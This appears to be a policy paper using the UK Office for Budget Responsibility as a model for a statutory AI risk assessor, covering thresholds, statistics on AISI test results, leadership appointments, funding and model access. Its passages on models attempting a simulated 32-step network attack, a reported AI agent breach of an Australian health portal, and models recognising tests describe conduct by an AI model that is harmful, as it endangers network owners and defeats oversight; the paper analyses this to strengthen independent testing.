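Ministers set the yardstick for the OBR's yearly verdict, although the House of Commons must approve a new version of the Charter before it takes effect. Ministers can also change how often the OBR applies the yardstick. The OBR's March *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) left out the verdict before Parliament had finished amending the Act, because the new Charter no longer required one and the OBR assumed the Finance Bill would become law by the end of the financial year.

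Under the Act, the OBR must assess whether the government is "likely" to achieve the mandate, which it takes to mean a chance above 50%. Its central forecast is a median, so it considers a better outcome and a worse one about equally likely. If the central forecast clears the target by even £1, the chance of meeting the target is just above 50%, and the OBR reports that the government is on course to do so.

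In October 2026 the OBR forecast a current budget surplus of £14.5 billion in 2029–30. The rule requires a surplus in that year, so the headroom is the full £14.5 billion, or 0.4% of GDP. Receipts and spending will each exceed £1.5 trillion a year by the end of the forecast, so a 1% error in either would be about as large as the headroom.

Errors of that size are typical. Since 2010 the median gap between the OBR's three-year-ahead forecasts and the outcome has been £34 billion, more than twice the headroom of £14.5 billion. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, half of them are smaller than 0.67 standard deviations, so a median gap of £34 billion implies a standard deviation of about £50 billion. The headroom is then 0.29 of a standard deviation, which would give the government a 61% chance of meeting its rule.

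The OBR's published probability is lower, at 56%, because the OBR allows for a wider spread of outcomes. It puts a 60% chance on the current budget being between a deficit of around £70 billion and a surplus of around £100 billion. On a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about £100 billion, so the headroom is only 0.14 of a standard deviation and the probability is 56%. The difference most likely arises because a few enormous misses, such as the one caused by the pandemic, widen the spread while barely moving the median. To raise the probability to 60%, the government would need headroom of about £25 billion, and to raise it to 70%, about £50 billion.

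The government can therefore be judged on course and still have a 44% chance of failing. The verdict was the same in November 2025, when the headroom was £22 billion and the probability of success was 59%. The OBR does report when it expects the government to miss a target or breach a limit. In October it found that welfare spending was on course to exceed its cap by £3 billion. Ministers have frequently raised that cap since they introduced it in 2014.

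The 56% also depends on ministers doing what they have promised. If fuel duty stayed frozen, the headroom would be £10 billion and the probability on the same bell curve would be about 54%. A government can meet the debt target with promises it never keeps, which the Lords Economic Affairs Committee calls a notable flaw in the rules. Borrowing stayed at around 5% of GDP for four years, even though every forecast since March 2022 had it falling by about half a percentage point a year. The OBR attributes this to the 2022 energy price shock, weaker growth than it expected, and successive governments' decisions to postpone cuts in borrowing.

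### Who should set an AI threshold?

There is no official threshold for AI risk, so somebody would have to write one for an assessor to apply. Copying the OBR's one-half test would usually be a mistake. A government that narrowly misses a borrowing target can try again the next year, but almost nobody would call a model safe if it had a 10% chance of helping someone start a pandemic, even though 10% is below one half. The threshold would have to be lower for more severe harms. One half makes more sense as a test of capability, such as whether a model is more likely than not to complete a particular attack.

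Ministers are the obvious choice to set the risk threshold if the bill follows the 2011 Act. They answer to voters, and how much risk to accept in return for the benefits of AI is a political choice. They could also update the threshold quickly, but that would let them raise it when a popular model was about to fail, as chancellors have loosened fiscal rules they were about to break.

Parliament could write the threshold into the Act, which would make it much harder to change. But the technical details might be out of date within a year, and MPs may not have time to amend the Act. The assessor knows the tests best and could revise them as models improve. But if it also decided how much danger the country should tolerate, critics could fairly accuse it of making policy.

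Developers understand their own models better than anyone, and some have published thresholds for them, but they also profit from releasing the models. Even if every company acted in good faith, different thresholds would stop the assessor from comparing models across companies.

The best arrangement would have ministers propose a threshold for unacceptable harm, based on likelihood and severity, and the Commons approve it. The assessor would then choose the tests that show whether a model has reached the threshold. Developers could comment on both the threshold and the tests. Who acts when a model reaches the threshold is a separate question.

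Any numerical threshold will distort behaviour. The economist Ben Zaranko told peers that the emphasis on OBR scoring favours policies with measurable effects over smaller or more innovative reforms, according to *The UKs fiscal framework* (2025), a summary by Care England, a trade body for care providers. Another witness, Helen Miller, added that officials spend too much time gaming the scoring. Developers would have a similar incentive to prepare a model for the official test while neglecting closely related dangers. The assessor could keep some tests secret and change them often, but this would make results from different years harder to compare.

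The Future Governance Forum's *Do the UK’s fiscal rules need to change?* recommends moving away from fixed numerical targets towards judgement, partly to stop people fixating on headroom. An AI assessor that relied on judgement would be harder to game, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it had treated two companies alike. A numerical threshold that triggers a closer look, followed by a reasoned judgement, would keep some of the benefits of both approaches.

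### Three successes in ten attempts

AISI has already produced the kind of result that a capability threshold would use. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the Anthropic model, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a later version completed it in 6 of 10. The threshold could be, for example, that a model is more likely than not to succeed on a given attempt.

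The observed rates are 30% and 60%, but ten attempts are a small sample. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate, using a method that would capture the true rate about 95 times in 100 if testers repeated the whole exercise many times. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small samples. For an observed rate *p* in *n* attempts, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

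where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With ten attempts and a rate of 0.3, this becomes (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 11% to 60%. With a rate of 0.6 it becomes (0.792 ± 0.359)/1.384, or about 31% to 83%.

Both intervals include 50%, so the earlier version might succeed more than half the time and the later one less than half. The improvement between them is also uncertain. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the twenty attempts, the two versions would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time.

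With ten attempts, the whole interval falls on one side of 50% only if the score is nine or ten, or zero or one. If the later version kept succeeding 60% of the time, AISI would need roughly 100 attempts to be confident that the true rate was above 50%. For the earlier version, about 30 would be enough.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but they may not be, because each attempt uses the same model on the same network. If one obstacle tends to stop the model every time, or one feature of the network always helps it, ten attempts provide less information than ten independent ones would, and the true intervals are wider.

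The OBR bases its verdict on which side of the line its best estimate falls, and does not require 95% confidence. By that standard, the later version of Mythos, at 60%, passes the threshold and the earlier one does not. An assessor who began by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would now put the chance that the true rate exceeds one half at about 73% for the later version and about 11% for the earlier one.

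If a bill specified only "more likely than not", the assessor would have to choose between these standards. Using the best estimate always produces an answer, but another ten attempts could easily reverse it. Waiting for 95% confidence avoids most false alarms but might leave a dangerous model unflagged for weeks while testing continued. A sensible compromise would be to act provisionally on the best estimate, publish the interval with it, and require more attempts whenever the interval includes the threshold.

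The unit of measurement matters at least as much. A model that succeeds 30% of the time fails the test for a single attempt, but it has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts. Even at the bottom of the earlier version's interval, about 11%, seven attempts would raise the chance above one half. Real defenders might notice the first attack and block the second, so this arithmetic overstates the risk for some networks, but an attacker who can try thousands of different networks avoids that problem. The threshold should therefore be defined by what the model can achieve within a specified budget of time, money and attempts.

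### From a capability to a harm

A model's success rate on a simulated network measures what it can do under particular conditions. A forecast of the chance that it will cause serious damage in Britain next year has to account for much more than the model. Somebody has to want to carry out the attack and get past the developer's safeguards, the target has to have weaknesses like those in the simulation, and its defenders have to fail. The assessor can test the safeguards itself, but the intelligence agencies know more about hostile groups, and water companies know more about their own computers.

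If the assessor could estimate each of the four factors in this chain only to within a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 81 in the worst case. The errors would probably partly offset one another, but the final number would still be far less reliable than the test result it started from.

The bill should therefore impose separate duties to measure each model's capabilities and to report periodically on the likelihood of harm. If the assessor merged them, a careful measurement would make a speculative forecast seem more precise than it is, and critics of the forecast might dismiss the measurement too.

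The OBR's scenarios offer a way to connect the two. In October it examined what would happen if energy prices rose much further than it expected, building up the effects in layers rather than giving a single estimate. Higher energy prices alone would add £7 billion to borrowing in 2027–28. The OBR then added the effect of higher interest rates, and then of higher wages, which would reduce borrowing because people would pay more tax. An AI assessor could start with what the model does in the laboratory, then show how the danger changes if someone defeats its safeguards, and then if the target is poorly defended. Readers who disagreed with one layer could still use the ones beneath it.

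### Official assessor or second opinion

The bill must also set the status of the assessor's findings. They could be the government's official assessment, as the forecasts of the OBR and its Belgian and Dutch counterparts are for their governments. Or they could be a second opinion, as in the United States, where the Congressional Budget Office forecasts for Congress and the president's own budget office forecasts for the White House. An AI assessor could not replace developers' testing, but Parliament could decide whether it replaced other risk assessments within government or competed with them.

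Giving one body the official role would stop ministers from choosing the more convenient of two official answers, and would make the public less likely to conclude that nobody knew. It would also bring scarce specialists together and spare developers from repeating the same work for several agencies.

A single body can still be wrong, and outsiders need a way to notice. In 2025 the OBR expected the economy to grow by 1.9% in 2026, while forecasters in the City of London expected 1.1% on average, as City AM reported. By October 2026 the OBR had cut its forecast for the year to 1.2%. One year is not enough to show that the City forecasts better, but people could see at the time that the OBR was unusually optimistic, because anyone can get economic statistics and build a rival forecast.

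An official AI assessor would be much harder for outsiders to check than the OBR is. If only the assessor could test a model before release, and it missed a dangerous capability, there might be no equivalent of the average City forecast to reveal the error. Even a second team would offer limited protection if it used the same tests.

On balance, the British arrangement is the better one to copy, as long as the law makes the assessor official but not exclusive. Departments would use its findings as the government's own. Universities, foreign institutes and companies would still be free to test models and disagree, and the assessor would have to explain any large difference between their results and its own. Britain already has more than one official forecaster. The Treasury Committee notes that the Scottish Fiscal Commission produces official forecasts for the Scottish government, and the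 2011 Act requires the OBR to co-operate with the Commission.

### Checking the record

The Act provides several checks on the OBR's performance, the most frequent of which is a yearly assessment of its past forecasts. The June 2026 *Forecast evaluation report* examined the forecasts for 2024–25 and set priorities for improving the OBR's methods. One chapter evaluated the October 2024 forecast of growth in 2025 using fiscal multipliers, which are estimates of how much a change in tax or spending affects the size of the economy. If the OBR can trace an error to a particular assumption in this way, it can change that assumption before the next forecast.

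The OBR's non-executive members, who don't make the forecasts, provide another check. They must keep the OBR's work under review and assess each year whether it has used its discretion and met the standards of objectivity, transparency and impartiality. The first non-executives started in June 2011 and had formed an oversight board and an audit committee by September, according to the OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2011-12* (2012).

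At least once in every five-year period, the non-executives must also appoint an outside person or body with relevant expertise to review some of the OBR's reports. The current period began in October 2025. The OBR must publish the review and lay it before Parliament, so it cannot withhold a critical one. But the non-executives choose both the reviewer and the reports, which gives them some room to favour the OBR. An AI bill could reduce this by giving a parliamentary committee a say in choosing the reviewer.

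An AI assessor could adopt all of these checks, but the yearly evaluation would work less well for forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose the assessor estimates a 1% chance of a catastrophic AI incident each year. If that is right, there is a 90% chance of ten years without one. If the true risk is 5% a year, the chance is still 60%, so a decade without an incident would be weak evidence that the assessor was right. Ruling out an annual risk of 1% or more with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without an incident, and the models would have changed radically long before then.

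Successful warnings make the assessor's record even harder to judge. If the assessor finds a dangerous weakness and the developer fixes it, nothing happens, and the assessor may look alarmist. The OBR faces a similar problem when a chancellor responds to a poor forecast by raising taxes, but it's milder because the OBR can estimate how much the new policy changed the result. Nobody can count the attacks that a repaired safeguard prevented.

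The assessor should therefore also make forecasts that it can check soon. Before testing a new model, it could record how many of ten attempts at the simulated network attack it expects to succeed, then compare that with the result. It could predict how many serious incidents companies will report in the next year. It could count the dangerous capabilities that others discover in a model after the assessor has tested it, which would reveal some of what it missed. Poor results would be a reason to doubt its estimate of catastrophic risk, though good results would not prove that estimate right.

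External reviewers could help by repeating a sample of the tests, and they would need to review AISI more often than every five years. On the OBR's timetable, AISI, which Sunak announced in November 2023, might not have its first external review until November 2028.

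## Appointing, removing and funding the leadership

Ministers cannot tell the OBR which methods to use or what to conclude. A chancellor who wanted more favourable forecasts would have to replace the forecasters with more sympathetic ones, or leave the existing ones too short of money to do the job properly. Under Schedule 1 of the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the chancellor cannot appoint or dismiss the OBR's leaders alone, but the Treasury sets the OBR's funding.

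### How the veto works

The chancellor nominates a chair, who must have knowledge or experience relevant to the OBR's main duty. The Treasury Committee then decides whether to consent, and if it refuses, the chancellor has to find somebody else. In practice the committee questions the nominee in public before deciding, though the Act doesn't mention a hearing. The other two members of the Budget Responsibility Committee go through the same process, except that the chancellor must consult the chair before choosing them.

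Each of the three serves a five-year term and can serve at most two. Apart from a transitional rule for the first members, the Act allows shorter terms only for non-executives, although HM Treasury's *Treasury launches recruitment campaign for Chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility* describes the terms as "up to 5 years". The fixed length matters because a chancellor who could appoint a forecaster for 18 months at a time would in effect keep that person on probation.

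The chancellor can dismiss a member for missing more than three months of meetings without permission, going bankrupt, committing misconduct, breaching the terms of appointment, or otherwise being unable, unfit or unwilling to do the job. An unwelcome forecast is not a ground for dismissal. The chancellor sets many of the terms of appointment and might be tempted to look for a breach, but the Treasury Committee must also consent before any of the three is dismissed.

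According to the Treasury Committee, George Osborne gave it this power because he wanted "there to be absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body". The power is unusual. For many other senior public jobs, a committee of MPs holds a pre-appointment hearing and publishes its opinion of the candidate, which the minister may ignore. In 2016, for example, the Education Committee declined to endorse Amanda Spielman as chief inspector of schools in England, and the education secretary appointed her anyway.

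The veto only works if MPs are willing to use it. Seven of the Treasury Committee's 11 members are Labour MPs, so blocking a Labour chancellor's nominee would require votes from some of the chancellor's own party. The power may still influence appointments that the committee approves, because a chancellor who expects opposition can choose a less partisan candidate. Outsiders wouldn't see this, so a run of approvals doesn't show that the veto is useless.

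### Seven months without a chair

Richard Hughes resigned on 1 December 2025, after people gained early access to the OBR's November forecast. The Treasury advertised for a successor on 20 February 2026. At his hearing on 15 July, Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, told the Treasury Committee that applications had closed at the end of March, that a panel of civil servants and one outside expert had interviewed him on 8 May, and that he had received the offer on 19 June (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The committee published its consent the next day.

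MPs were annoyed about the timetable. Beyond The Vote's *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair* (2026), a summary of the committee's report, says that the Treasury gave them three weeks' notice of the hearing. The committee had asked for nominations at least four and a half months before the existing member leaves, to leave time to find another candidate if it rejected the first. No chancellor could have given that much notice after a sudden resignation. But the resignation doesn't explain why the advertisement took almost three months, and the committee complained of the Treasury's "leisurely approach". It warned that a future committee could ignore any request to hurry.

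The delay also made the veto harder to use. Because of the ten-week notice period, the Treasury had to commission the forecast for a Budget on 28 October by mid-August. If MPs had rejected Haskel on 15 July, the Treasury would have had about five weeks to find a replacement before the forecast began, and its first search had taken 17 weeks from advertisement to offer. At a hearing in June, John Grady, a Labour member of the committee, asked the minister, Torsten Bell, whether the Treasury had a contingency plan in case MPs refused, and Bell did not describe one. Late nominations put pressure on MPs to consent, whether or not a chancellor intends this.

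In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 16 June, Grady also questioned whether the OBR could lawfully carry on without a chair. He pointed out that under the Act the OBR "is" to consist of a chair and other members, and argued that it was not properly constituted. Bell replied that the two remaining members, David Miles and Tom Josephs, were operating fully within the Act and had already produced the spring forecast. Steve Farrington, a Treasury official, added that the Act provides for vacancies.

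Farrington was right that a vacancy does not invalidate the OBR's work, as Schedule 1 explicitly provides. Grady's argument was stronger when he said that leaving the post empty for too long would not respect what Parliament intended. The Act sets no deadline for filling it. A government that disliked the OBR could therefore leave its leadership incomplete without asking MPs to approve a dismissal, although nobody has shown that this was the motive in 2026.

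An AI bill should give the minister perhaps three months to nominate someone. After that, the remaining leaders could choose an acting chair, subject to the committee's consent. A long vacancy would probably harm an AI assessor more than it harmed the OBR, because a chancellor can reschedule a Budget but cannot control when a developer releases a model.

The committee could reject Haskel but could not choose anyone else from the shortlist, and it did not know whether the Treasury had turned down somebody better. Haskel accepted that he had less experience of fiscal forecasting than his predecessor. One MP worried that with Haskel and Miles, two of the three leaders would be former members of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, and that the public finances might get less attention. Haskel answered that Josephs and the staff were strong in that area.

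The committee's veto also cannot keep a good leader in place, because its consent is needed for a dismissal but not for a resignation. Hughes resigned less than five months after the committee completed its scrutiny of his reappointment in July 2025.

The fixed term survived a change of government leadership. Rachel Reeves nominated Haskel in the same week that Keir Starmer announced he would step down, and LBC's *Jonathan Haskel chosen to be next head of UK fiscal watchdog* reported that a new chancellor was expected to deliver the next Budget. By September, John Healey was chancellor, with an OBR chair he had not chosen and could not remove without the committee's agreement.

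### The non-executives

The OBR's non-executive members assess each year whether it has had complete discretion, so they are best placed to report that ministers have put pressure on the forecasters. But the OBR nominates them and the chancellor appoints them, so they owe their positions to both the forecasters they review and the minister they might have to criticise. The Treasury Committee cannot veto their appointment or dismissal.

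Their terms can also be short. Baroness Hogg, who chairs the oversight board, accepted a second term of only one year, to June 2027, according to the government's announcement, *Baroness Hogg has been reappointed as a non-executive member*. Dame Susan Rice left when her term ended on 19 June 2026. The Act requires at least two non-executives, but Hogg was the only one from then until November. For several weeks that summer, before Haskel's confirmation, the OBR had three members when the minimum was five.

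The two new non-executives are Jayne Almond, who chairs a bank, and Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre. ABC Money's *Chancellor approves Jayne Almond and Ciaran Martin for OBR oversight board* (2026) reports that Martin had advised the OBR's non-executives on their review of the early access to the November forecast. An AI assessor would hold details of dangerous weaknesses in unreleased models, so it would need someone with his background even more than the OBR does.

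Parliament could give the committee a veto over an AI assessor's non-executives too. The same 2011 Act gives the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, a stronger version of this protection. Its chair recommends the other non-executives to the Public Accounts Commission, a parliamentary body, which appoints them or asks for another name.

### Which MPs would decide?

No law gives MPs a say over AISI's leaders, fixes their terms or limits the reasons for removing them. The Cabinet Office announces senior appointments, as it did with Jade Leung. In its 2026 report, the Treasury Committee noted "in passing" that Osborne's argument for its veto might apply to other independent bodies whose chairs the government appoints. The committee did not mention AI or recommend a particular change, but Osborne's argument would apply to an AI assessor, which would also need outsiders' trust.

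The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee would be the obvious group of MPs to hold the veto, except that Burnham has now divided up the department it was set up to scrutinise, and a different committee oversees the Cabinet Office, AISI's new home. The science committee does have recent experience of vetting appointments, including the chair of UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research. Beyond The Vote's *Pre-appointment hearing for the Chair* (2026) quotes the committee asking the candidate to set clear measures of success so that it could hold the organisation accountable.

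Under the 2011 Act, if the Treasury Committee is renamed or its functions move to another committee, the veto passes to the renamed or successor committee. The Speaker of the House of Commons settles any doubt. An AI bill could name the science committee and copy this clause. Otherwise, if a prime minister reorganised government departments, the veto could be left with MPs who no longer follow the subject.

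MPs would find it easier to judge a candidate's independence than their technical ability. The Treasury Committee tests nominees for both "professional competence and personal independence". Its chair, Dame Meg Hillier, asked Haskel whether he had filled in the committee's questionnaire himself, whether anyone had suggested different answers, whether the government had approached him about the job, and whether he had ever belonged to a political party. MPs need no technical knowledge to ask these questions or understand the answers, but few could tell whether a candidate knew how to design a test that a model would not recognise as a test.

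The bill could require the interview panel to include several outside specialists, rather than the single one who interviewed Haskel, and to give the committee a written account of the nominee's technical strengths and weaknesses. MPs would still make the decision, but they would not have to rely on the candidate's own description of their skills. The bill could also require at least one leader to have worked on testing AI models and another to know about national security.

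Dame Harriett Baldwin, a Conservative, pressed Haskel at length about his earlier statement that a bill on employment rights would reduce growth. He broadly stood by it but said the size of the effect depended on details still out for consultation. Candidates to lead an AI assessor will often have said publicly how likely they think a catastrophe is. MPs should ask what evidence would change their minds, but disqualifying everyone with a known view would exclude most people who have thought seriously about the problem.

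### Shares and careers in AI companies

The OBR's leaders mainly have to avoid political bias. An AI assessor's leaders would also have to avoid commercial bias, and many of the best-qualified candidates will have worked for the companies whose models they would examine. Banning these companies' former employees would exclude people who know how developers build and test models. The bill should be stricter about shares than about past jobs, because a candidate can sell shares.

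Suppose a leader owns £2 million of shares in an AI developer and a critical report would cut the share price by 10%. Publishing it would cost the leader £200,000, probably more than a year's salary. Leaders should therefore have no direct holdings in AI developers or in companies that depend heavily on them, such as some chipmakers. Banning every indirect holding would be impractical, since ordinary pension funds own shares in Microsoft and in Alphabet, Google's parent company.

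Employees of private companies often hold shares or options that they cannot sell freely. A blind trust, the usual remedy for a public official, works badly here because the official knows what went into the trust and benefits from a higher price until the trustee sells. A candidate who could not sell before taking office should have to give up the shares or turn down the job. The assessor would lose some good candidates this way, but it would otherwise be very hard to persuade the public that a reassuring report about the company was honest.

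A leader who used to work for an AI developer could stay out of decisions about that company's models for a fixed period, perhaps two years. That would leave two of the three leaders to decide. If two of the three came from the same company, only one would be left, so the bill should allow no more than one recent employee of any one developer. A leader who stood aside could still help a former employer by being unusually harsh about its competitors, so the non-executives should look for that pattern when they review the assessor's work.

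Future jobs could matter as much as past ones. Under the 2011 Act, the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, cannot work for the Crown or for any body the office audits for two years after leaving. Schedule 1 has no equivalent rule for the OBR's leaders, although the chancellor could put one in their terms of appointment. An AI bill should include a similar ban on working for developers. It might also have to provide former leaders with pay for some of that time, since the ban would keep specialists out of the best-paid part of their profession.

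The Comptroller and Auditor General also serves a single ten-year term, so never needs reappointment. An OBR chair who wants a second term needs the chancellor to nominate them again, and the Treasury Committee cannot force the chancellor to do so. This gives the chair some reason to avoid a quarrel with the chancellor towards the end of the first term. A single term of six or seven years would remove that incentive for the leaders of an AI assessor. Ten years would be too long, because their technical knowledge could go out of date.

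### Who pays the testers

The Treasury may pay the OBR whatever it "considers appropriate" and attach conditions, and the Act guarantees no minimum. A chancellor who could not persuade MPs to remove a troublesome chair could still cut the OBR's budget.

Laura van Geest, who carried out the most recent external review of the OBR, warned that a government could undermine a seemingly independent body by underfunding it. She recommended a rolling budget, and Haskel told MPs he understood the Treasury had adopted one covering three years. Typically, the government adds a new third year to such a budget each year and leaves the next two as already agreed, so a minister angry about this year's report can do little damage until the third year. But this protection depends on the Treasury's willingness to keep to the agreement.

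Grady asked Haskel what he would do if a chancellor cut his funding. Haskel said he would first talk to the Treasury. His "nuclear option" would be to tell the committee that the OBR could not do all its tasks with the money it had. The committee could then embarrass the chancellor, but it would have no power to restore the money.

Parliament gave the National Audit Office much better protection. The office's chair and the Comptroller and Auditor General prepare an estimate of its needs for the Public Accounts Commission. The commission must consider any advice from the Treasury, but it decides what figure to put before the House of Commons.

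An AI assessor would need this protection more than the OBR does because its costs would be higher and less predictable. The OBR is small and works to a regular timetable, whereas AISI already costs about £66 million a year and developers decide when it will be busiest. Getting more reliable results also costs more, since running a simulated attack 100 times instead of ten would take roughly ten times as much computing.

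Ministers could reduce such a body's resources without announcing a cut. If its costs rose by 10% a year while its budget stayed at £66 million, after three years it could buy only three-quarters as much as before. They could also hold down its salaries. The OBR's staff are civil servants, and the prime minister, as Minister for the Civil Service, must approve their pay. An AI assessor under the same rule might have enough money to hire a specialist but not be allowed to offer a competitive salary. The National Audit Office's employees are not servants of the Crown, which makes it a better model for a body that has to compete with AI companies for staff.

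The bill should have the assessor submit its budget estimate to a parliamentary body, as the National Audit Office does, and fix its core budget for three years on a rolling basis. It should also create a separate computing reserve for the assessor to use when several important models arrive at once. The Treasury would lose some control over spending, and might reasonably object that every public body would like the same terms.

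Developers could fund the assessor instead. Voluntary contributions, including free computing, would be a poor choice because a company could withdraw them after a critical report. A compulsory levy would avoid that problem if the law set the formula and gave companies no say over how the assessor spent the money. But the income would come from a handful of firms, most of them foreign, and could fall sharply if one left the British market, so Parliament would still have to guarantee the budget.

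## Securing access to models and company information

An assessor with independent leaders and a secure budget can still do little if nobody has to show it anything. Section 9 of the 2011 Act deals with this for the OBR in four short subsections, which work because the OBR studies the government, and government departments hold most of what it needs. An AI assessor would mostly need access to models and information that belong to companies in California.

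### What section 9 gives the OBR

Section 9 of the 2011 Act gives the OBR a right of access, "at any reasonable time", to all government information that it may reasonably require for its main duty. The OBR can also require anyone who holds that information, or is accountable for it, to provide help or an explanation. Without this second right, a department could comply by sending a spreadsheet that no outsider could interpret.

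Government information means information held by a minister or a government department, whoever produced it. A company's figures therefore count only once a department has them. The right also does not override any other law that restricts disclosure. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 Explanatory Notes* (2011) give data protection law and duties of confidentiality as examples, and rule out access to confidential taxpayer information. The Treasury had never needed that information for its own forecasts, and the government aimed to give the OBR everything the Treasury had previously received.

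The OBR can manage without taxpayers' records partly because officials at HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, and the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, run many of the detailed models. OBR staff supply the economic assumptions, question the results and take responsibility for the final judgement. A memorandum of understanding between the OBR, the Treasury and these two departments covers each one's responsibilities, the coordination of the forecast and the sharing of information, according to the OBR's website. The OBR's staff of about 50 could not do all this work themselves, so they depend on officials to tell them what the models leave out.

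### The missing £9.5 billion

In March 2024 this arrangement failed. The Treasury sets departments' budgets, and its officials are usually the first outsiders to learn that a department is likely to overspend. While the OBR was preparing its March forecast, the Treasury knew about pressures on departments' 2024–25 budgets and did not disclose them. In July Rachel Reeves, the new chancellor, announced that her predecessors had left a £22 billion overspend, and the OBR began reviewing its March forecast.

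The OBR published that review with the October 2024 Budget. It put the undisclosed pressures at £9.5 billion, after allowing for offsetting savings, and concluded that its forecasters would have reached a materially different judgement about departmental spending if they had known about them. The sum is less than half of Reeves's figure, but the OBR counted only pressures the Treasury knew about and had not disclosed before the March forecast, while Reeves counted the pressures as they stood in July, including some that had arisen since.

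The OBR had a legal right to all of this information, but it would have had to know what to ask for, because section 9 lets it demand information without obliging the Treasury to volunteer any. The memorandum of understanding didn't prevent the failure either, although the current version dates from November 2023, four months before the forecast. The Treasury accepted all ten of the review's recommendations, which were broadly meant to give forecasters fuller and more regular information about the pressures on departments, and to have them question that information more closely.

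An AI bill should therefore require developers to report certain things without being asked. The need is greater than in government because AI companies have no equivalent of a general election. The OBR's review followed a change of government, when a new chancellor had a political interest in revealing what the last one had left out.

### Why the same words would miss the companies

If Parliament copied section 9 into an AI bill, the assessor would have a right to any information about AI that ministers and departments held, including documents a developer had already given to the Cabinet Office. But if the developer had supplied those documents in confidence, subsection (4) would probably let the Cabinet Office withhold them.

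AISI's files are currently government information because AISI is part of the Cabinet Office. If Parliament moved AISI's testers to a new body, the bill would also have to transfer their records and their agreements with developers. Otherwise, the new body might have to start by asking the government for the results of tests its own staff had run.

An assessor would need information from developers as well as access to their models. In 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone recommended in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that developers send the government a "training run report" before and during training, and before and after release. Each report would include the amount of computing power the developer had used and the results of every evaluation it had run. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted these reports as well as access to the model because developers can run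 some evaluations that the government can't, using a model doesn't reveal everything about it, and a report can arrive before the model is finished.

The third reason has become more important since then. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. To investigate a similar breach, a British assessor would need the logs of what the agent did, and testing the finished model would be a poor substitute.

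The OBR's right to an explanation would be worth copying, because testers need the developer's engineers to tell them which version of a model they have, how its safeguards work and why a test has failed. The engineers' role would resemble that of the tax officials who run models for the OBR, but unlike those officials, they may own shares in the company being assessed. The assessor would therefore have to repeat some of the developer's tests instead of only asking about them.

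### Six weeks in autumn 2026

For most of its short life, AISI could claim good access to models. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations given Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the American government had already blocked Anthropic that year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In July MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for access to critical technology.

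On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a group of approved partners, and AISI had not tested it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. That month AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

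On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An unnamed American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and said this was its policy for every new frontier model.

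On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in a speech the Cabinet Office published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The Telegraph had reported a White House U-turn the day before. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, and the interruption itself may have been longer or shorter. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 41 days when Narayan spoke.

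Only parts of this are on the record. AISI's director has confirmed that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release but did get Astra, and a minister has confirmed that it was testing Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October. The White House request is well sourced but less certain. Politico relied on unnamed people, and a British official confirmed its story to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House responded immediately. Mint treats AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was following the request, but Anthropic launched the model more than three weeks before Politico's story, and its only stated explanation was that the model was available to American organisations.

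The only model Narayan named in his announcement came from Google, whereas the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express noted that he did not specify all the models under evaluation, and that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest generation of models, but added that a country using somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

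If Politico was right, the companies may have been willing to give AISI access. Most arguments for a statutory right of access are based on companies being reluctant to grant it. A British law can put pressure on a company, but much less on the company's own government.

### How goodwill could soften a report

An assessor that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to soften its report on the current one. Suppose AISI expects to test ten more models from a company, and a blunt report would raise the chance of losing access to all ten from 5% to 15%. On average, AISI would then test one fewer model. An honest official could conclude, perhaps correctly each time, that milder wording served the public better, but together the reports would understate the risks.

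De Zoete's letter shows how much AISI relies on its relationships. "The trusted relationships AISI holds enable us to test a range of models," he wrote, as Mint reported. The letter doesn't show that AISI has softened its findings, and its unflattering account of how Anthropic's Mythos behaved in testing is some evidence that it hasn't. But outsiders can't tell how often AISI has held back, because they can't compare its drafts with its published findings.

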